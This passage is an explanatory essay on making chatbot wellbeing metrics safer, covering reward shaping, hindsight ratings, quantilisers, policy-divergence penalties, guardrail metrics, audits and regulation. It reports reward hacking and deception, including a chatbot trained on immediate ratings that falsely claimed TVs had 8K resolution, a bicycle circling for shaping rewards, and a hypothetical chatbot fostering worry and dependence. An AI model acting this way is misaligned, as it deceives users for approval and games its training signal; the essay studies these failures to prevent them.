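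Neth's replacement, called Actual Balance, assumes that some good omitted by the proxy is currently above its minimum, and that any outcome that reduced it to the minimum would be worse than the present. Full optimisation pushes every omitted good to its minimum, so under these assumptions it must eventually leave people worse off than they started. The argument needs only a ranking of outcomes, not exact quantities of wellbeing. For the woman with the aunt, the argument implies that if a life with no time for relatives is worse than the one she has, optimising the score far enough will make her life worse.

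The conclusion holds only for the long run, and the model does not specify how soon the decline begins. The argument that a chatbot's wellbeing score could cause value capture is still philosophical, supported by familiar examples from fitness trackers, schools and universities.

### Whether a gameable score can still beat engagement

Neth's model also supports a reply on behalf of imperfect measures. In one of its examples there are two goods, happiness and beauty, whose amounts x and y must satisfy

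2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Total value is the amount of happiness plus the amount of beauty. The best possible outcome has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty cannot be measured and people maximise happiness alone, they end up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty.

| Starting point (happiness, beauty) | Total at the start | Total after maximising happiness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 6 | 4.25 | −1.75 |
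| 2, 2 | 4 | 4.25 | +0.25 |

In both cases, maximising the proxy gives a result about 2.4 short of the ideal, but from the poorer starting point this is still better than doing nothing. A developer considering a wellbeing score has to compare it with the current alternative, usually engagement or approval, rather than with the ideal. A wellbeing score with all the flaws described here can still leave users better off than the measure it replaces.

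Actual Balance is also less plausible for products than for people's lives. Neth defends it on the grounds that there is usually some reason for the way things are. That may be true of how a person divides their week, but it is less likely to be true of a feed that a company has tuned for years to maximise viewing, because the feed is the result of optimising a proxy. Such a product may start so far from balance that optimising for even a crude wellbeing score would improve it.

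Carroll and colleagues' simulation supports the same conclusion. Both of their penalties are rough, and the one based on users' initial preferences would, by itself, reward a system for keeping users as they are. The system trained with both still did far better by the users' original standards than one trained only to maximise current satisfaction.

These comparisons assume that everything else stays the same when a company switches measures, but a survey three months away gives a system more time to change the person answering it. Regulators and journalists discount minutes watched because they recognise it as a commercial figure, whereas a rising wellbeing score could persuade them that a product is safe, even if the score rose because 125 unhappy people had stopped replying.

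## Which methods make a wellbeing proxy safer to use?

A company that adopts a flawed wellbeing score can limit the harm by improving the score, optimising it less strongly, checking it against other measures, or letting people overrule it. Governments can also ban particular tactics regardless of the score. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from simulations or from tasks much simpler than helping someone live well.

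### Signals that look further ahead

Anderson and colleagues discuss a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. One comforting answer may be harmless, but repeated comfort over several weeks can delay an honest look at the relationship. Rating each reply separately would not penalise this pattern. They propose three kinds of training signal that could penalise it, each more expensive than the last.

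The easiest method is to have a judge score single replies for a set of markers. The judge checks whether the reply helps the user live with not knowing instead of settling the question too soon, invites them to consider their partner's point of view, and comforts them without confirming what they believe. Psychological research links such habits to wellbeing, but researchers would still have to show that replies with these markers leave users better off. Until then, a model could learn to add "it's hard not to know" to every reply, just as models can learn phrases that benchmark judges favour.

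A value model takes more resources, but it can read part of a conversation and predict the eventual outcome. Developers can then reward each reply for improving the predicted outcome. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for therapy-style dialogue, reports that researchers have rarely checked whether reward models capture long-term therapeutic goals. It is also hard to tell which reply helped in an emotional conversation. A common technique is to compare several continuations from the same point, but *MICA* (2026) points out that a user's state depends on what the model has already said, so two attempts at a conversation diverge from the first reply and rarely reach the same point again.

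The signal that is hardest to collect comes from comparing whole conversations or series of conversations. A developer would prefer those that end in less regret or greater clarity to those that end with the user wishing they had seen the problem sooner. The developer then doesn't need to work out how much each reply contributed to the outcome, but each comparison requires two outcomes, which may take months to observe.

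### What reward shaping can and cannot fix

Developers who reward a system for intermediate progress can easily teach it the wrong behaviour. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point every time it goes forward and back. It therefore scores more by circling for ever than by reaching the goal. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle did this, riding around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

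If a chatbot were rewarded whenever a user's mood rose and not penalised when it fell, it could similarly learn to let worry build up and then relieve it, because that would earn the most reward.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, prevents this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this bonus for moving from s to the next state s′:

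bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count in full. If the bicycle's potential rises by 3 with each step forward, it must also fall by 3 with each step back. A loop then lowers the total reward by 2 points, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

With no discounting, the bonuses along any route add up to the final potential minus the initial one. The proof assumes that every route ends in the same final state, so this total is the same whatever the system does, and the bonuses can't change which behaviour is best. The original paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, also shows that, unless the designer knows more about the task, only this kind of bonus is certain not to make a worse policy look best.

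In a conversation, the condition about the final state requires the developer to subtract the last prediction when the real outcome arrives. Suppose the predicted life satisfaction in three months is 6.0 at the start and 6.5 after a soothing reply, and the user later reports 5.8. The reply first receives a bonus of 0.5. The developer then subtracts the prediction of 6.5 and adds the real 5.8, a change of −0.7, which brings the total to −0.2. Without this step, the reply keeps its bonus of 0.5, and the system learns to raise predictions.

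Shaping helps with credit assignment because the system gets information after each reply instead of once in three months. But it can't correct the final reward. If the developer rewards return visits at the end, even perfect shaping only helps the system learn more quickly to maximise them. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a system trained with shaping bonuses makes the same updates as one that uses the potentials as its initial estimates of each state's value. Good initial estimates speed up training, and further training corrects bad ones, but neither changes the system's objective.

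### Asking after the consequences

Users often rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so a chatbot can earn a good rating by making them too hopeful. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried collecting ratings after the outcome instead. They simulated the outcomes because exposing real people to the consequences of bad advice would be slow and possibly unethical.

In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers who were choosing between three products. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $500 when a $400 product was suitable scored 0.8.

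When the simulated customers rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, training on their ratings steadily raised satisfaction while the true score fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to say that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Satisfaction and the true score rose together when a language model simulated what happened after the purchase before the customers gave their ratings. Restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same contrast, and in a study with real people, the chatbot trained with hindsight also scored better on both measures.

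The method works partly because a television's resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot says about it. The simulator can therefore predict the outcome of a purchase without reading the conversation, so flattery can't influence the prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator then gives the chatbot no reason to deceive. This protection is weaker for advice about a relationship, because the conversation itself may change how the user feels and acts. A simulator that ignored the conversation would miss this effect, while one that read it might be swayed by a soothing reply, as a rater would be. Hindsight also doesn't correct for any change the chatbot has made to users' standards by the time they look back.

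Any method that trains on simulated people depends on how realistic those people are. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared training on whole simulated conversations with training on single replies in real ones. Training on whole conversations has the advantage that it can reward a clarifying question whose benefit comes later, but it consistently matched or beat training on single replies only when the simulated user was sufficiently human-like. The study concerned collaboration on tasks, and a simulated user whose wellbeing changes realistically over three months would be much harder to build.

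### Optimising less

A developer can also keep a flawed score but optimise it less strongly. Suppose 100 counsellors each write a reply to the user who asks about their partner. Fifty replies are curt, with an approval score of 2 and a value to the user of 0. Forty are ordinary, with an approval score of 5 and a value of 2, and nine are thoughtful, with an approval score of 7 and a value of 4. The last promises that the partner certainly loves the user and invites the user to ask again every night. It has an approval score of 10 and a value of −20.

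| How the chatbot picks a reply | Average approval | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 100 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| At random from the top 50 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| At random from the top 10 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| At random from the top 5 | 7.6 | −0.8 |
| The highest-scoring reply | 10 | −20 |

Choosing among the top 50 or the top 10 keeps part of the gain the approval score can offer, though far less than the 4 points a perfect measure would give. As the choice becomes stricter than that, the gain disappears and serious harm follows.

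A quantiliser is a system that chooses at random from the best-scoring fraction of some familiar set of actions. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a system that picks from the top 10% can cause at most ten times the expected harm of one that picks from the whole set. The example reaches this limit, since the harmful reply is picked one time in 100 from the full set and one time in ten from the top 10.

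The guarantee depends on the quality of the familiar set. If the replies came from a chatbot tuned for engagement for years, ten of the 100 might be promises, and those would fill the top 10. MIRI also reports that quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Over ten nights, a user has about a 10% chance of getting the harmful reply at least once if the chatbot picks from all 100 replies, but 65% if it picks from the top 10.

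*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers on three simple computer games with misleading scores. One score, for example, rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, which taught it to fall over. Quantilisers did better than full optimisation in all three games. The abstract reports that they outperformed the baselines, but their results against plain imitation of human players were mixed. A quantiliser that copied the top 1% of demonstrations did much better than imitation in the hopping game, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

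Carey also shows that the guarantee requires the proxy's errors to be mainly overestimates, with a limit on how far it can underestimate an action. If the proxy can badly underestimate good actions, either imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee. A mood score taken at the end of a chat could badly underestimate a painful but useful conversation.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

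Developers who use RLHF already limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains when such a penalty works. It starts from a familiar policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the target are correlated. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short journey times as long as people drive normally. When the researchers trained automated cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move faster, and drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block slip roads, so the correlation observed in normal driving did not cover this behaviour.

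They prove a lower limit on the improvement in the target, with both gains in standard deviations under the familiar policy:

gain in target ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²))

Here r is the correlation between proxy and target under the familiar policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from that policy's. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, then when the proxy rises by 1, the target must rise by at least 0.5. If harder optimisation raises the proxy by 2 but increases χ² to 9, the guaranteed gain in the target falls to 0.25.

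Weak correlations make the guarantee nearly useless. One platform's predictions of survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers. If r is 0.2 and χ² is 1, the proxy would have to rise by more than 0.98 before the formula guaranteed any gain. The imperfect correlation between survey answers and long-term wellbeing would weaken the guarantee further.

RLHF usually penalises each action separately for differing from what a reference policy would do. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend also penalising changes in the situations the system reaches. In a simulation of diabetes care, one policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, yet the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a chatbot could be only slightly more reassuring than before in each reply, yet after some months leave a user unable to sleep without consulting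 it.

The table shows how well each policy achieved the true goal, and higher numbers are better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Familiar policy | Proxy with no penalty | Usual penalty on actions | Recommended penalty | Trained on the true goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
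| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

With the recommended penalty, the system achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic task. For the chatbot, which answered single messages, penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent, so the small difference comes from using χ² instead of the usual KL measure.

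These results are a best case, because the table uses the penalty strength that gave the best true score, which a developer working on wellbeing can't see. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires measuring the correlation between the proxy and wellbeing.

Early stopping has the same difficulty. A developer who saves copies of the model at intervals during training can release the last one made before wellbeing began to fall, but only by measuring wellbeing for each copy. Comparing copies may still be the best use of scarce long-term surveys, because a company with far too few survey answers to train on may have enough to compare four copies, provided the differences between them are large.

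### Several measures instead of one

A guardrail metric is a measure that a new version must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if the version improves on the main goal. The effect depends heavily on which measure is the goal and which is the guardrail. In 2020 Facebook reduced posts that users called bad for the world only as far as it could without lowering the number of sessions too much, so engagement was the guardrail. Slingshot AI excluded prompts that failed its checks and then chose the remaining prompt with the highest retention, so retention was still the goal.

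Suppose a company has four new versions of a chatbot. Wellbeing is in standard deviations and retention in percentage points.

| Version | Change in wellbeing | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.05 | −6 |
| B | +0.03 | −1 |
| C | +0.01 | +2 |
| D | −0.02 | +8 |

If the company maximises retention and only requires that wellbeing doesn't fall, it releases C. If it maximises wellbeing and accepts a loss of up to 2 points of retention, it releases B, which is three times as good for users. Under the second rule, engagement is a limit, so the company can stay in business but has no reason to increase use for its own sake.

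The company might instead combine the two columns, counting each 0.01 of wellbeing as one point of retention. The totals for A, B, C and D are then −1, 2, 3 and 6, so the company releases D, the only version that harms users. If it counts each 0.01 of wellbeing as two points, it releases B. A weighted sum is therefore another proxy. The company still has to choose the weights, and a system can maximise the sum by offsetting losses on one measure with gains on the other. Thomas and Uminsky advise companies to use several metrics and not to combine them into a single score.

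Several measures together are harder to game than one. Thomas and Uminsky cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. For the same reason, SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, set performance measures over three different time horizons. But these examples concern employees, who have limited time to look for loopholes. Training an AI system can search far more thoroughly, and if some behaviour improves every measure while harming something they leave out, training will find it.

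Laidlaw and colleagues observe that adding constraints to training shifts the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. Optimisation also tends to use up whatever slack a constraint allows. If the constraint lets wellbeing fall by up to 0.01 at each release, ten releases can lower it by 0.1 without a violation. Measuring each release against a fixed starting point, instead of the previous version, would prevent this.

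A guardrail also needs enough data to work. With 1,000 survey answers per group, a company can reliably detect only effects of about 0.125 standard deviations or larger, so a rule that blocks versions with a statistically significant fall in wellbeing would let D through almost every time. The company could instead release a version only if the data rule out a fall of more than, say, 0.02 standard deviations. That would be an effective safeguard, but it would take tens of thousands of answers, so small developers could hardly ever release anything.

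### Outside audits

A second measurement that the organisation doesn't control can help reveal when people are gaming a target. Thomas and Uminsky use the case of English hospitals in the 2000s to show how such gaming happens. The hospitals had to see emergency patients within four hours. Official figures showed that they did so for 90% of patients, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Some hospitals had made patients wait in ambulances outside.

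Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining metrics with qualitative accounts and involving the people most affected, and the 2022 version of their paper adds external audits of algorithms. For chatbots, Anderson and colleagues want any company that sells a wellbeing mode to disclose whether it optimises that mode for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They also want companies to rerun the same tests after each major update and publish whether the model has become more affirming. Companies should also, in their view, compare which groups of users the model agrees with and which it challenges.

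An auditor could check most of this from outside by sending the same prompts to each version. To find out whether users are better off, the auditor would need the company's records or an independent survey of its users. The auditor would also need a standard to judge by, and using an existing benchmark would mean accepting its weaknesses.

### Letting people overrule the numbers

*Building less-flawed metrics*, a guide to designing measures, concludes that metrics can't deal effectively with every problem and that an organisation may have to rethink what it uses them for. The guide doesn't tell organisations to abandon numbers. A company could still use its scores to find candidates for release and have people decide which to release.

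OpenAI moved in this direction after it released a GPT-4o update despite testers' unease. Until then, according to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, while tests for hallucination and deception mainly tracked progress. The company promised to let problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality block a launch. It also planned an optional early test phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

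Experts catch faults that nobody has written a test for. But experts who talk to a model for a few hours can't observe how it affects someone over three months, and they are unlikely to see behaviour that only 2% of users encounter. Volunteers for an early test may like the model more than other people do. A veto also works only if someone is willing to use it when the usage figures are good.

Written principles give the experts, and the training process, something more definite to apply. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for working code without wanting to learn to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having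 other sources of support. OpenAI's Model Spec rules out flattery, and since October 2025 it has also told models to respect users' ties to other people and avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional dependence.

Both documents are a better guide to what a good adviser would do than any retention figure, but a company still has to check whether its model follows them. OpenAI said in 2025 that stating goals is not enough without strong tests. It had extensive tests for privacy and forbidden content, and was still working on other areas. A company that trains its model on a second language model's grades of how well each reply complies has created another score to optimise.

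The length of the test also matters. Denton and colleagues note that methods which train a model on written principles still generally judge isolated outputs, as the wellbeing benchmarks do. To test a rule about reliance, a judge would need to read all ten nights of questions about the partner. Applying Anthropic's standard properly would also require asking users later whether they endorsed their reliance.

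Anderson and colleagues suggest that a wellbeing mode should watch for patterns such as repeated reassurance-seeking, lost sleep or dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions while people use it. If it noticed one, it could slow down, name the pattern and ask whether the user wanted a different kind of help. It would suggest outside support only if milder steps failed. This approach addresses the problem of the user who asks for reassurance every night, and it doesn't need a wellbeing score. However, the system would have to remember sensitive conversations and tell dependence from ordinary need, and it could annoy people who have good reasons to ask again.

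### Banning particular tactics

Legislators can avoid measuring wellbeing by regulating specific practices. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, does this for companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide or self-harm. For users they know to be minors, operators must also show a break reminder at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue.

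An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this clause before passing the bill, so the law doesn't forbid companies from training a companion for engagement. It also doesn't require operators to measure wellbeing in general. They must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and from July 2027 they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because a company got better at noticing distress or because more of its users were distressed.

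China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 came closer to regulating the objective. Under the draft, providers could not make replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction a design goal. They also had to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction, and prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The regulator may have softened these duties before the rules took effect. Even in the draft, providers had to look for signs of distress and dependence but did not need evidence that users' lives were going well.

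Duties of this kind are easiest to enforce when an inspector can see the practice in the product, such as a reminder that appears after three hours. A ban on designing for addiction covers more but is harder to enforce, because a company that trains on return visits can sincerely say that addiction was never its goal, and a regulator would need to examine its reward signals and release criteria to show otherwise. Narrow rules, however, leave companies free to pursue the same objective by other means. A practice that is easy to check may also be ineffective, and OpenAI's figures on break reminders don't show what effect the reminders have.

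### Whether a careful company would lose its users

Almost all of these methods could reduce use, and companies may fear losing customers to competitors that don't adopt them. Some evidence supports this fear. In one trial, most people chose a sycophantic style. Users protested when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, and two months later the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Anderson and colleagues find it a credible objection that an assistant built for long-term wellbeing could put people off by seeming intrusive or moralising. They propose keeping the mode optional, which reduces this risk.

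They are less willing to rely on product features, such as role settings and warnings, without changing how the model is trained. They argue that if the underlying model still learns from approval, these features will keep working against its training, and a company that keeps optimising its product may gradually remove the features.

There is also evidence that companies can benefit from not maximising engagement. Sending fewer notifications reduced Facebook use at first but increased it within a year, and YouTube's watch time recovered within three months after it demoted tabloid-style videos. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of a very warm chatbot faded over a month. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people were more satisfied with the chatbot that gave them accurate advice. Optimising a measure can also damage a business. Thomas and Uminsky describe how the American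 bank Wells Fargo treated the number of products per customer as a sign of lasting relationships, and its employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent.

In the encouraging cases, the change improved the product in a way that users could notice within a year, so they had a reason to stay or return. A shopper, for example, soon discovers whether the television has 8K resolution. But the user who asks about their partner every night might stop opening the app because a candid reply had helped, and the company would record the same loss as if a competitor had taken them. No published experiment shows that a company can make up for these losses, through recommendations to friends or otherwise. Where it can't, a rule that binds every competitor protects a careful company better than good intentions.
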